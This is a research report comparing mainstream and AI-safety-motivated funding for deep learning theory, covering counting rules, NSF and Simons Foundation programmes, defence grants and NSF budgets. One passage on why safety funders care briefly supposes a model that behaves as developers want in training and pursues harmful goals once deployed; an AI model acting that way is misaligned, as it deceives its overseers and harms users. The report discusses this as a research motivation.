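# How Much Money, Staff and Computing Power Go to Deep Learning Theory: Mainstream and Safety-Motivated Funding Compared

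## What is being compared, and how research money is counted

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning behind most current AI systems, from image classifiers to chatbots. An algorithm adjusts the numerical settings, or parameters, of a neural network in many small steps, each meant to reduce a measure of error on example data (the loss), so nobody writes out the rules the system follows. Engineers found most of the working methods by trial and error. Deep learning theory is the mathematical or scientific work that tries to explain how networks train, represent information, and behave on inputs outside their training data. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, trace the field back to the first artificial neurons of the mid-twentieth century and concede that theory still plays little role in everyday practice.

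Science agencies and foundations fund deep learning theory as basic research. Other funders worry about advanced AI and hope the results will help make it safe. These safety-motivated funders have a practical reason to compare how much each group spends, because the value of another grant depends partly on how few resources the problem already receives (its neglectedness).

### Two questions in deep learning theory

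A network generalizes when it does well on data it did not train on. Older statistical thinking gives some reason to expect large networks not to generalize, because a model with more parameters than data points can fit its training data perfectly in infinitely many ways, many of which amount to memorizing. In a 2016 experiment, Zhang and colleagues showed that image-recognition networks could fit pictures with random labels, where there is no pattern to learn, and yet generalize well when trained on pictures with correct labels.

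Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains this with a much simpler model. Take a polynomial with many terms and penalize the higher-order terms more heavily than the lower ones. If the data lie on a straight line, countless wiggly curves pass through every point, but the penalty favours the line. Wilson's name for such a preference, which rules nothing out, is a soft inductive bias. A bound from learning theory makes the idea exact. With probability at least 1 − δ,

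R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ · √[ (log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n ]

where R(h) is the expected error of the learned function h on new data, R̂(h) is its error on the n training examples, Δ is the range the error can take, and P(h) is a weight fixed for h before anyone looks at the data. The number of parameters does not appear. If simple functions get high weights, a huge network that ends up computing a simple, compressible function earns a strong guarantee. Wilson cites a bound of this family that caps the error of a network with millions of parameters at 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with at least 95 percent probability.

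Part of the old puzzle has an answer, though Wilson leaves open why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias toward compressible solutions. Wilson also notes that many large language models do not have more parameters than data points, so the textbook version of the puzzle applies less directly to the systems that most worry safety funders.

Theorists also ask when, during training, an ability appears. The standard example is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but starts to get unseen examples right only much later. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, looked for something similar in language models of 35 to 130 million parameters. They tested the models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and split the pairs by whether the decisive phrase had appeared word for word in the training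 text. For five grammatical phenomena, the models reached 80 percent accuracy earlier on the pairs whose phrase had appeared than on the others. Random splits of the same sizes rarely produced such a long lag. However, the researchers kept only phenomena where they could measure a transition, and they dropped a sixth phenomenon that showed no lag. The result therefore shows that the effect can occur in language-model training, but not how often it does.

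*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists several competing explanations of grokking, including the size of the network's weights and a shift from "lazy" to "rich" training. In that shift, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the network first fits the data with roughly the internal features it started with, which generalize poorly. Later the features change, and training finds a more structured solution. Singular learning theory, which relates what a model learns to the geometry of its loss function, offers another account of such stages.

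### Why funders concerned with AI risk pay for it

Both questions bear on whether a safety test can be trusted. If a dangerous ability can appear after a small increase in scale or training time, then tests on an earlier version give limited assurance about the final model, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes in *Learning Theory* that training data fix a model's behaviour only on a narrow range of inputs, and that infinitely many functions agree on those inputs but differ elsewhere. In the worst case, a model acts just as its developers want during training and pursues harmful goals once in use. A theory of training might let developers predict this and adjust the training while it is under way. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) adds that most alignment techniques work by shaping the training data, so their success depends on how data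 shape what a network learns. Open Philanthropy, a large safety funder that now calls itself Coefficient Giving, includes theory among the 21 research areas in *TAIS RFP* (2025), its guide to a call for research proposals, but prefers experiments wherever they can settle a question. It wants theory for the questions they cannot settle, such as those that would require a search through every possible input. The phrase "deep learning science for alignment" refers to the theory and controlled experiments on how networks learn that such funders support in the hope of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

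### Sorting by motive and sorting by topic

Mainstream and safety-motivated funders can pay for identical science, which makes the spending awkward to sort. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international guide to research statistics, illustrates the same problem with a defence ministry that pays for fuel cells to power remote military posts. The project is energy research in content but defence in purpose, and the manual recommends sorting government budgets by purpose.

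Two definitions follow the same approach:

- **Mainstream funding** is money from science agencies, defence agencies and foundations whose stated aim is basic science, technology or training. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is the obvious case.
- **Safety-motivated funding** is money that someone gives or spends in order to reduce risks from advanced AI.

This comparison includes grants for deep learning theory and classifies each as mainstream or safety-motivated according to the funder's reason for giving it. For example, if a foundation set up to reduce AI risk gives a university mathematician $600,000 over three years to prove theorems about grokking, the grant counts as safety-motivated, even if the mathematician has no interest in AI risk. An NSF grant for the same theorems counts as mainstream.

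It is hard to tell from a paper why the research was funded. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) acknowledges support from the European Research Council, the Israel Science Foundation, Google, Meta, Yandex and several private donors in a single sentence, so readers can't tell how much of the work each one supported. Evidence of motive has to come from funders' own programme documents. Such corporate gifts don't fit the definition of either mainstream or safety-motivated funding well.

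### Three boundaries

Topic has fuzzy edges too, so each estimate needs a stated boundary.

| Boundary | Mainstream side | Safety-motivated side |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Programmes whose own description names deep learning theory or an equivalent | The same test, applied to safety funders |
| Middle | The narrow total plus identifiable theory grants inside wider programmes | The same |
| Wide | All foundational machine learning | All technical AI safety |

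This report calls money inside the narrow boundary labelled funding, and theory money from a programme with a wider purpose unlabelled funding. NSF (2020) and the Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics and basic science, invited proposals on the "Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning". That title is enough to place the programme inside the narrow boundary. Open Philanthropy's call falls outside it because theory was one area among many. The middle boundary includes the call's theory grants, and only the wide boundary includes the whole call.

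The narrow boundary is the easiest to document, but it certainly misses most of what a mathematics department does on an ordinary grant. The middle boundary comes closest to the question, but it depends on someone's reading of grant titles and abstracts. The wide boundary compares two different topics and measures the fields around the theory, so it can mislead anyone who treats it as a measure of the theory itself.

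### Counting rules

**Commitments and spending.** A commitment is a sum promised over a grant's life. The OECD manual distinguishes seven stages in a government budget, from first forecasts through the legislature's vote to legally committed money and payment, and the figures can differ at every stage. Quinn (2026) reported in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* that NSF was more than a billion dollars behind on grants as the American fiscal year neared its end in September 2026. The administration had also cancelled many existing awards. An old announcement is therefore weak evidence of what a laboratory received. Where a funder publishes actual spending, this report uses that figure instead of the commitment.

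When only a commitment is known, this report annualizes it by dividing it by the number of years it covers. The OECD convention instead assigns a project to the years in which the government budgets for it, so a five-year award of $10 million, budgeted all at once, counts as $10 million in the first year and nothing in the next four. In a field this small, one such award could substantially change the comparison. Annualizing gives $2 million in each year, but it treats projects as if they spent evenly.

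Funders often announce ceilings and planned spending. NSF offered its deep learning projects "up to" a given amount, subject to the availability of funds. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy said it expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and possibly much more if it received good applications. This report treats ceilings as upper limits and labels planned spending as planned until a record of awards can replace these figures.

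**Currency.** This report converts other currencies to US dollars at the average exchange rate for the year in which the funder made the commitment. The exchange rate matters less than most of the other choices about how to count the money. For example, £10 million is $12.5 million at a rate of 1.25 and $13.5 million at 1.35.

**People.** One full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full-time work for a year, so five professors who each give a fifth of their time make one FTE. The number of names on a grant is a poor guide to FTEs. For example, the Simons Foundation's *Policies & Procedures* set no minimum share of working time for the investigators the foundation supports.

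**Indirect costs.** Universities keep part of most grants for buildings and administration, including rent, utilities and accountants' salaries. American universities negotiate a rate with the federal government and apply it to most of a project's direct costs, the money that goes to the research itself. Simmons University's *Policy on Indirect Costs* (2025) gives a federal rate of 49 percent. The Simons Foundation allows 20 percent, and Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* allows universities 10 percent. Federal rates may fall because NSF has announced a standard rate of 15 percent, though the cap faces opposition (Ayele, *Yale Challenges NSF's Indirect Cost Cap*, 2026).

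### From a five-year award to a yearly research budget

The NSF–Simons terms are a convenient example because each funder's half of the budget follows that funder's own overhead rules. The example here is a project at the ceiling of $10 million over five years, at a university assumed to have the same federal overhead rate as Simmons, 49 percent.

1. Annualize: $10 million over five years is $2 million a year, half from each funder.
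2. Simons half: indirect costs are 20 percent of direct costs, so direct costs are $1,000,000 ÷ 1.20, or about $833,000.
3. NSF half: $1,000,000 ÷ 1.49 leaves about $671,000.
4. Add the two: about $1.5 million a year reaches the research.

The 49 percent rate applies to the direct costs, not the whole grant. A common mistake in the third step is to take 49 percent off the total, which would leave only $510,000.

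The example also assumes that every direct cost carries overhead, which is rarely true. NSF commonly excludes equipment, participant support and most of any large subaward. If $200,000 of the NSF half went to such items, overhead would fall from about $329,000 to $263,000, an effective rate of 36 percent. Three economists describe this pattern in Statecraft's *How to Save Science Funding*, where they say that negotiated rates often exceed 50 or 60 percent but universities receive much less. At NSF's proposed 15 percent, with no exclusions, the yearly research budget in the example would rise to about $1.7 million.

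### The ratio, and why no official statistic reports it

The quantity to estimate is

ratio = mainstream money ÷ safety-motivated money

with both sums for the same year and inside the same boundary. A ratio of 4 means that mainstream funders spend four dollars for every safety-motivated dollar. Both sums include indirect costs unless the text says otherwise. That choice flatters the mainstream side somewhat. If every mainstream dollar carried 49 percent overhead and every safety dollar 10 percent, a ratio of 4 would shrink to about 3 once only direct research counted.

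The ratio of mainstream to safety-motivated funding is more uncertain than either sum alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that mainstream funding is between $10 million and $20 million and safety-motivated funding is between $5 million and $10 million. The ratio could then be anywhere from 1 to 4. Some money could also be counted in both sums, such as UK AISI's alignment fund of more than £27 million, which governments, companies and philanthropies jointly finance.

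Official statistics do not show how much money goes to either mainstream or safety-motivated deep learning theory. The OECD sorts government research budgets into 14 objectives, such as health, energy, defence and the general advancement of knowledge. None of them is the reduction of risks from AI, and the finest recommended subdivisions are as broad as "natural sciences". These budget figures also leave out private philanthropy and company spending, which supply much of the safety money. Surveys of the universities that do the research would not fill the gap because, as the OECD notes, recipients cannot always connect the money to the funder's purpose. A single agency's accounts are hardly more detailed. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) groups money by scientific directorate and treats artificial intelligence as one agency-wide investment, so theorems about grokking fall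 under the same heading as applied robotics. Comparing the two kinds of funding therefore requires adding up individual programmes and grants.

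## The NSF–Simons collaborations and other programmes that name deep learning theory

Since 2020, four American programmes have named the mathematics or science of deep learning, or something very close to it, in their descriptions. NSF and the Simons Foundation jointly funded the oldest, Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning (MoDL). NSF then ran two more alone, and the Simons Foundation launched its own in 2025. Published figures for MoDL differ by a factor of two, and the budget of NSF's newest programme appears a third as large on one government web page as in the programme's full rules, even though this should be the easiest mainstream money to count.

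### Two funders, two teams and $20 million

In its January 2020 call for proposals, NSF expected to have $10 million for two five-year projects, and the Simons Foundation would add up to $10 million. Each project could receive up to $2 million a year from the two funders combined, so funding both at the maximum would take the full $20 million.

When NSF named the winners later that year, it said each team would receive $10 million over five years. The University of California, Berkeley led one team, the Collaboration on the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning, and Johns Hopkins University led the other, THEORINET. *UC Berkeley to Lead $10M NSF/Simons Foundation Project* (2020), a Berkeley press release run by BigDATAwire, gave $10 million for the Berkeley team alone. *Penn Researchers Join NSF-Simons Foundation Collaboration on the ‘Foundations of Deep Learning’* (Lerner, 2020) gave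 the same sum for THEORINET.

The Swiss university EPFL had a professor on the Berkeley team and reported something different. According to EPFL's *Emmanuel Abbé part of team that wins deep-learning research award*, the two teams would split a total of $10 million. The mistake is easy to make, because $10 million is the right figure for each funder and also for each team:

| | NSF | Simons Foundation | Team total |
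|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley team | $5M | $5M | $10M |
| THEORINET | $5M | $5M | $10M |
| Funder total | $10M | $10M | **$20M** |

EPFL may have mistaken one funder's contribution for the programme's total funding. NSF's account deserves more weight because NSF was funding half the programme.

Payment records also fit a total of $20 million better than $10 million. Kindora, a website that compiles foundation grant data, lists a 2025 payment of $1,000,000 from the Simons Foundation to Berkeley for the collaboration, and one of $825,000 to the University of Pennsylvania for THEORINET. If the teams had shared $10 million, the Simons half would have averaged $500,000 a year per team. One payment can cover more than one year, so these records are not conclusive on their own, but they agree with NSF's announcement.

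A single entry in these records may not show the total funding. Grantome, which republishes federal grant data, lists $2 million for the Berkeley award, with a budget period from September 2020 to August 2025. That is only the fiscal year 2020 portion of NSF's $5 million. NSF had planned the MoDL awards as continuing grants, which it funds in instalments, so an early copy of the record leaves out later instalments. The Simons Foundation paid its THEORINET money to each university separately. Its 2021 tax return, *Form 990-PF*, lists $330,000 for Johns Hopkins and has a separate entry for Duke University.

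The awards total $20 million, but they are easy to miscount. Counting only NSF's share, or relying on EPFL's figure, gives $10 million. Treating the Berkeley, Penn and EPFL announcements as three separate grants gives $30 million, and including other announcements, such as Duke Engineering's *Duke Researchers Join National Effort to Demystify Deep Learning*, would raise the total further. Someone who assumes the $10 million per team is NSF's money alone, and adds an equal amount for Simons, gets $40 million. Adding the $20 million in the call for proposals to the $20 million in awards, which came from that budget, also gives $40 million.

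The Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing, a research centre on the Berkeley campus, hosts most of the Berkeley team's activities. Kindora lists a $3.75 million payment to the institute in 2025. The institute covers all of theoretical computer science, so that payment isn't labelled funding for deep learning theory. Including it would nearly quintuple the Simons money Berkeley appears to have received for deep learning theory that year.

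Both teams' research clearly belongs in the count. The Berkeley team set out to test three hypotheses, which NSF and the Simons Foundation describe in their summary of the awards:

- Extra parameters make a network easier to train.
- A network that fits its training data exactly can still generalize, because the training process itself favours some solutions over others.
- Many layers let a network build complicated functions out of simple ones.

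The hypothesis about exact fits addresses the puzzle that Zhang and colleagues raised with their randomly labelled pictures. THEORINET's programme was broader and included proofs about what networks can represent and when training converges, as well as the design of new architectures, which is closer to engineering. All of the money still counts as labelled funding.

### Smaller teams, and then no separate budget

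In 2021 NSF held another competition, this time without the Simons Foundation, called SCALE MoDL ("SCALE" is short for "Stimulating Collaborative Advances Leveraging Expertise"). NSF explained that many approaches in the first competition had been better suited to smaller teams. It expected to spend $15 million on 15 to 20 awards, each worth up to $1.2 million for up to three years.

Fifteen awards at the maximum would have cost $18 million, so the average had to be lower, between $750,000 and $1 million. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nowak will lead project to investigate the mathematical underpinnings of deep learning* (2021) reports one award in this range, a $900,000 grant to the engineer Robert Nowak.

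The 2021 call, which NSF's website describes as a replacement for the 2020 one, replaced only the rules for applicants. The Berkeley and Johns Hopkins teams kept their five-year grants from the 2020 call, so the two sets of awards overlapped from late 2021 and their yearly amounts have to be added together.

NSF's suggested topics for SCALE MoDL ranged from optimization theory to privacy safeguards and algorithmic fairness, and some projects may have had little to do with how networks learn. The $15 million is therefore an upper limit on the programme's spending on theory as well as on its total spending.

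After that competition, NSF kept the name but gave it no budget of its own. In a later letter, NSF told researchers to send such proposals to its existing programmes and to start the titles with "MoDL:". One result is a $300,000 award for *Toward a Mathematical Foundation of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which seeks a theory of how neural networks learn through trial, error and reward. The money counts as unlabelled funding, along with NSF's ordinary grants and its AI institutes, even though the topic is plainly deep learning theory and the title carries the MoDL label.

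### Is the $8.5 million a yearly figure?

NSF's current programme is Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence (MFAI). NSF's 2024 entry for it on Grants.gov, the US government's site for grant applicants, gives expected funding of $8,500,000, with awards of $500,000 to $1.5 million. The entry gives no period for the $8.5 million, so the figure could easily be mistaken for the programme's whole budget.

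In its full call for proposals, *Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), NSF expects to spend up to $8.5 million "per year" on new awards. It set deadlines in October of 2024, 2025 and 2026, and planned up to 15 36-month awards in each competition. At $8.5 million each, the ceiling for the three competitions is $25.5 million.

The $8.5 million "per year" must be the most that each competition can commit over the full three years of its awards, or about $2.8 million a year per competition. It can't be the amount each group of winners receives every year, because that would total $25.5 million per competition, and 15 awards at the maximum of $1.5 million come to only $22.5 million. Spending would reach $8.5 million a year only when awards from all three competitions overlap, which can't happen before 2027.

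Only some of the awards have public figures. Two NSF records share the title *Mathematical Frontiers of Generative AI*, one for $600,000 to the University of Washington and one for $200,000 to the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Both run from September 2025 to August 2028. The project has at least two awards with the same title because NSF requires universities that apply together to use one title. A researcher who deletes duplicate titles would therefore undercount the funding. It is safer to use award numbers, since each record has its own. The MoDL press releases create the opposite problem, because several universities announced the same $10 million and adding their figures inflates the total.

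The $200,000 for Wisconsin is below NSF's stated minimum of $500,000, which suggests that the minimum applies to a whole project and not to each university's part. At the size of the documented projects, $8.5 million would pay for about nine projects, well short of NSF's stated maximum of 15.

UCLA (2026) announced another MFAI grant, worth $1 million, which it shares with Purdue University. The researchers study AI systems that memorize examples from their training data and reproduce them. This grant and the one for the generative AI project bring the documented awards to $1.8 million, about a fifth of what one competition could commit.

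MFAI is broader than MoDL. The call covers statistical learning in general, and federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. However, much of what NSF asks for is deep learning theory. Its examples include training dynamics and in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Another example is double descent, in which a model's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the model grows. The programme's description lists the theory of deep learning among its goals, so the high total below includes all of the programme's funding, some of which goes to other kinds of AI.

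### The Simons Foundation on its own

In 2025 the Simons Foundation launched the Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation, led by the Stanford physicist Surya Ganguli. Its members treat a neural network as a complex physical system and study how the structure of the data, the course of training and the design of the network together produce abilities such as reasoning. The collaboration counts as a deep learning theory programme, although its title doesn't use the term, because it aims to explain how large neural networks learn.

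Collaborations of this type receive up to $2 million a year for four years, or $8 million in total, including indirect costs. The foundation may extend them for three more years, which would bring the maximum to $14 million. The extra $6 million isn't committed yet and would fall after 2026 anyway, so the count excludes it. If the foundation's usual overhead rate of 20 percent applies to the entire grant, about $1.67 million of each year's $2 million would pay for the research itself.

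The money comes from Simons Foundation International, and the Simons Foundation administers the grants. A search of only the Simons Foundation's tax returns may therefore miss it, and adding payments from Simons Foundation International to the $8 million would count the same grant twice.

The launch announcement doesn't state a start date. September 2025 is a reasonable assumption because OneNeuro Initiative's *Four Johns Hopkins scholars selected for Simons Foundation collaborations* (2025), dated 23 September, describes the university's members as recent appointments.

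The Simons Foundation's funding for the new collaboration is capped at $2 million a year. This equals the yearly amount of its half of MoDL, which supported two teams instead of one.

### Yearly totals, 2020 to 2026

The programmes' dates and sums are as follows. Dates marked with an asterisk are assumptions based on NSF's usual September start for these awards.

| Programme | Start and end | Announced money | Documented awards |
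|---|---|---|---|
| MoDL | Sept 2020 – Aug 2025 | $20M | Two teams, $10M each |
| SCALE MoDL | Sept 2021 – Aug 2024* | $15M | Wisconsin, $0.9M |
| MFAI, October 2024 deadline | Sept 2025 – Aug 2028 | Up to $8.5M | Washington, $0.6M; Wisconsin, $0.2M; UCLA and Purdue, $1M |
| MFAI, October 2025 deadline | Sept 2026 – Aug 2029* | Up to $8.5M | None |
| Physics of Learning | Sept 2025 – Aug 2029* | Up to $8M | No published sum below the ceiling |

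The MoDL end date comes from the Berkeley award, and the count assumes THEORINET kept the same schedule. The UCLA announcement appeared in January 2026, between the other MFAI awards and the likely next round, so its place in the table is also a guess.

The yearly figures spread each commitment evenly over its months, so MoDL's $4 million a year becomes $1.3 million for the last four months of 2020 and $2.7 million for the first eight months of 2025. Actual payments were less even. The two Simons payments that Kindora lists for 2025 together exceed the $1.3 million that an even schedule gives for the foundation's half that year. The figures use commitments because scattered payments like these are not a full record of both funders' spending.

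The low total includes only awards with a documented sum, and the high total assumes that the funders spent everything they announced. The low total counts the UCLA award from January 2026 and assumes it lasts the standard 36 months. It also assumes that Nowak's grant lasts three years. All figures are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

| Year | MoDL | SCALE MoDL | MFAI | Physics of Learning | Low total | High total |
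|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.3 | – | – | – | **1.3** | **1.3** |
| 2021 | 4.0 | 0.1–1.7 | – | – | **4.1** | **5.7** |
| 2022 | 4.0 | 0.3–5.0 | – | – | **4.3** | **9.0** |
| 2023 | 4.0 | 0.3–5.0 | – | – | **4.3** | **9.0** |
| 2024 | 4.0 | 0.2–3.3 | – | – | **4.2** | **7.3** |
| 2025 | 2.7 | – | 0.1–0.9 | 0–0.7 | **2.8** | **4.3** |
| 2026 | – | – | 0.6–3.8 | 0–2.0 | **0.6** | **5.8** |

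Over the seven years, the low total is about $22 million and the high total is about $42 million. The announced budgets, including all three MFAI competitions, add up to $68.5 million, of which about $26 million would pay for work after 2026.

The table leaves out some money that a world total should include. Germany's programme on the theoretical foundations of deep learning, SPP 2298, was still supporting conferences and awarding thesis prizes in 2025, and its budget would raise the total in several of these years. The US Office of Naval Research also awarded $7.5 million over five years for a theory of deep learning, according to Rice University's *Researchers set sights on theory of deep learning* (2020), but that grant belongs in a separate count of defence research. The MoDL figure is also slightly low, because the Simons Foundation had agreed to pay for the teams' annual meetings directly.

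The fall in the low total from $4.2 million in 2024 to $0.6 million in 2026 overstates the cut, because MoDL had two large awards with widely published sums and the programmes that replaced it have much patchier records. The high total is a better guide to the trend. It peaked at $9 million in 2022 and 2023, when both MoDL competitions were paying out, and had fallen by about half by 2025. That decline reflects a real gap between programmes, as the SCALE MoDL awards were due to run out by about August 2024 and NSF's next labelled awards began only in September 2025.

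The actual total for 2026 is probably much closer to the high estimate of $5.8 million than to the low one. The Simons collaboration surely costs something, and NSF probably made more MFAI awards than those whose records are easy to find. The least certain part of the high estimate is the $0.9 million for winners of the October 2025 competition, because those awards would have been due to start just when Quinn reported an NSF backlog, in September 2026. If they slipped into 2027 and everything else went to plan, labelled mainstream funding in 2026 was about $4.8 million. That is the most reasonable single figure for the year, with roughly two-fifths of it coming from the Simons Foundation.

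## Theory paid for through ordinary grants, institutes and defence research

Labelled programmes paid for perhaps $4.8 million of deep learning theory in 2026. Many university theorists also hold grants from general programmes for machine learning, statistics or signal processing. NSF had almost $9 billion to distribute that year, and a tenth of one percent of that is nearly twice the labelled total. The agency publishes a record of every award, but it is hard to decide which of the many thousands count as theory.

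### Finding theory in NSF's award records

The search has to be broad because theorists describe the same subject in different words. For example, NSF award 2536920 belongs to the statistical theory of deep networks, but its abstract uses the terms "DNNs" and "local adaptivity", so a search for only the phrase "theory of deep learning" would miss it. A better search combines any term for the networks (deep learning, neural network, DNN, transformer, self-attention) with any term for the theory (generalization, gradient descent, regularization, kernel, approximation, feature learning).

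NSF's programme codes help identify theory funding but work poorly on their own. The early-career award *Towards a Theory of Deep Learning*, number 2540142, carries the code "Machine Learning Theory", but also codes for signal processing and the automated design of microchips. According to NSF, the $200,000 award to Wisconsin for the mathematics of generative AI carries the "Machine Learning Theory" code too. Because that award is also labelled funding, anyone who searches by code will count it twice unless they remove it.

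A broad search returns many awards that merely use neural networks, so the next step is to classify the awards by their abstracts. It helps to read the abstracts of all the largest awards and a random sample of the rest, since misjudging one $5 million award matters more than misjudging ten small ones. An award clearly counts if deep learning theory is its main subject.

Award 2540142 clearly counts as deep learning theory. The Berkeley researcher Jason Lee leads the project, which first studies how training algorithms and network designs steer a network toward some solutions over others. It then compares trained networks with kernel methods, simpler models whose internal features stay fixed. If the networks are provably more accurate, their ability to learn new features may explain the success of deep learning. The rest of the project concerns how networks learn useful representations. The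 award also pays for workshops for schoolteachers, but subtracting their cost from a research grant makes little sense.

NSF award 2513966 is a borderline case. It has four objectives:

- a mathematical analysis of how two-layer networks train;
- a strategy for training deeper networks one layer at a time;
- an extension to noisy and corrupted data;
- applications to differential equations and other scientific problems.

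Only the analysis of two-layer networks is plainly deep learning theory, but the researchers also promise a rigorous analysis of their new methods, which could count if it explains training in general. It is reasonable to count a quarter of the award in the low estimate and half in the high one.

### One project, several awards

When universities apply to NSF together, each can submit its own proposal and receive its own award. NSF then pays each university directly, with a separate budget and overhead rate, and publishes a record for each award. This is why awards 2007517 and 2008559 have the same abstract. Universities can also apply through one lead institution, which passes money to its partners, in which case NSF publishes only one record.

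When a project has separate award records, as with the two generative AI awards, the amounts should be added. But if both records are drawn in a sample, they still describe only one project, so it is better to sample projects than award numbers and add up the money afterwards.

A researcher who changes university can cause the opposite problem. The Berkeley record for award 2540142 starts in July 2025, but Lee lists the early-career award under 2022. The most likely explanation is that the grant moved with Lee and received a new number. If so, there is an older record at Lee's previous university, and adding the full value of both would count some of the money twice. Grant Witness, a group that tracks American research grants, tries to filter out such transfers, but its count of new NSF awards can still include them (Ross, 2026, *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations*).

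The move also makes it hard to annualize the award in the usual way, by dividing its total by its length, as NSF does in its own statistics. The Berkeley record gives an estimated total of $582,958 over 23 months, ending in May 2027, which comes to $304,000 a year. But NSF's early-career awards normally last five years, and $583,000 is a plausible sum for all five. If it does cover five years, the annual figure is about $117,000, and the simple calculation is 2.6 times too high. The original award record would show which figure is right.

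The record also lists $508,848 as "obligated", meaning NSF has formally committed that much. This is a continuing grant, like the MoDL awards, so the estimated total is the better figure for calculating annual funding, provided NSF pays the remaining instalments.

### Correcting for the search's mistakes

Two corrections turn the search results into an estimate:

theory money = A × p ÷ r

where A is the annualized value of every award the search found, p is the share of that money that pays for theory, and r is the share of all theory money that the search caught.

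Suppose, with invented figures, that the search finds awards worth $60 million a year. In a random sample of 100 of those awards, theory accounts for 40 percent of the money, so the first estimate for theory is $24 million. To see what the search missed, the researchers compile a separate list of 50 theory awards from the acknowledgements of published papers, which usually give NSF award numbers. If the search found 40 of these 50, it caught about 80 percent of theory awards, and the corrected estimate is $24 million ÷ 0.8 = $30 million.

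With a sample of 100, and assuming the awards are of similar size, the true share could easily be anywhere from 30 to 50 percent, or $22.5 million to $37.5 million. Reading more abstracts would narrow that range, but it wouldn't resolve disagreements about borderline awards.

We have no real values for p and r, but NSF's total spending on AI allows a cruder estimate. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) implies that this total was about $636 million in fiscal year 2024. That total covers everything from robotics to education, so theory must be a small part of it. If theory's share is between 2 and 5 percent, which is only a judgement, NSF spent $13 million to $32 million on it. Labelled programmes and AI institutes account for a few million dollars of that, which leaves about $10 million to $25 million a year for ordinary grants.

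That would pay for roughly 85 to 215 awards the size of Lee's, at $117,000 a year each. Both numbers are believable given how much machine learning research American universities do, so the check doesn't narrow the range much. The estimate could be somewhat low, because NSF may not classify every statistics grant on neural networks as AI.

### The AI and mathematics institutes

In July 2025 NSF announced $100 million for five AI research institutes and a hub that connects the wider network. Capital One and Intel are partners in the round, so some of the money may be corporate. Only the Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning (IFML), led by the University of Texas at Austin, focuses on the foundations of the field. The other four work on materials, molecules, classroom teaching and AI assistants.

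IFML will receive $20 million over five years, according to UT Austin's *UT Expands Research on AI Accuracy and Reliability* (2025). The $100 million already includes this sum. Much of the institute's planned work is developing better generative models, including models for protein engineering and medical imaging. If 25 to 60 percent of the money goes to theory, that is $1 million to $2.4 million a year.

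Theory probably receives 0 to 2 percent of the funding for the other institutes and the hub. If their awards also last five years, they receive $16 million a year together and add at most $0.3 million a year to theory funding. The whole round therefore pays for about $1 million to $2.7 million of theory a year, or 5 to 14 percent of its budget. Institutes from earlier rounds would add to this.

NSF is also investing more than $74 million in six mathematics institutes, which mostly host visitors and workshops across all of mathematics. NSF's announcement doesn't specify how many years the money covers or how it is divided by topic. If it covers five years, the institutes receive about $15 million a year. NSF mentions the foundations of AI as one of several past results, so 1 to 5 percent is a reasonable estimate of deep learning theory's share, which comes to less than $1 million a year.

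### Defence research

Defence money is harder to trace. The clearest example is a $7.5 million grant from the Office of Naval Research, which Rice University announced in August 2020 for a team from seven universities. The whole grant counts as theory funding, at $1.5 million a year. It was scheduled to end around August 2025, so it adds nothing to 2026 funding unless the Navy extended it.

Defence agencies also make smaller grants to individual researchers. Lee, for instance, lists a 2021 Young Investigator Award from the same office. This estimate assumes that, across both kinds of grant, American defence agencies spend $6 million a year on basic research close to deep learning theory, the equivalent of four grants the size of the Navy's. If 25 to 100 percent of that is theory, the total is $1.5 million to $6 million a year.

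DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, has a programme called AI Quantified that seeks mathematical guarantees about what AI systems can do. This estimate assumes a budget of $10 million a year, because no documented figure is available. Such guarantees need theory but also a good deal of testing and measurement, so it seems reasonable to count 20 to 60 percent of the budget as theory, or $2 million to $6 million a year. A published budget for the programme would improve the defence estimate more than refining these percentages.

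### NSF's budget in fiscal years 2025 to 2027

An American fiscal year begins in October and is named for the year in which it ends. The president requests a budget, Congress passes one, and the agency then makes awards. At NSF, the amounts requested, passed and awarded have diverged.

| Fiscal year | President's request | Congress | New awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $10.2 billion | $9.06 billion enacted | About 8,650 |
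| 2026 | $3.9 billion | $8.75 billion enacted | About 6,200 by mid-September 2026 |
| 2027 | $3.96 billion | No final budget; House bill, $7 billion | Year began in October 2026 |

The Biden administration made the 2025 request and the Trump administration made the other two. The 2025 budget included $234 million for major construction that Trump then cancelled.

For 2026 the administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by 57 percent. It wanted to raise AI spending by 3 percent while cutting the computing directorate by 65 percent and the mathematical and physical sciences directorate by 67 percent. Theory grants usually come from those two directorates, so theory funding could have fallen even as AI spending rose.

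Congress refused and gave NSF $8.75 billion, a reduction of about 3 percent, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). Physics Today's *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts* reports that education programmes received $938 million, down from $1.17 billion the year before, so most of the reduction appears to have fallen on them. Lawmakers also told NSF not to cut any directorate by more than 5 percent from its 2024 level, according to Physics Today's *The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences* (2026).

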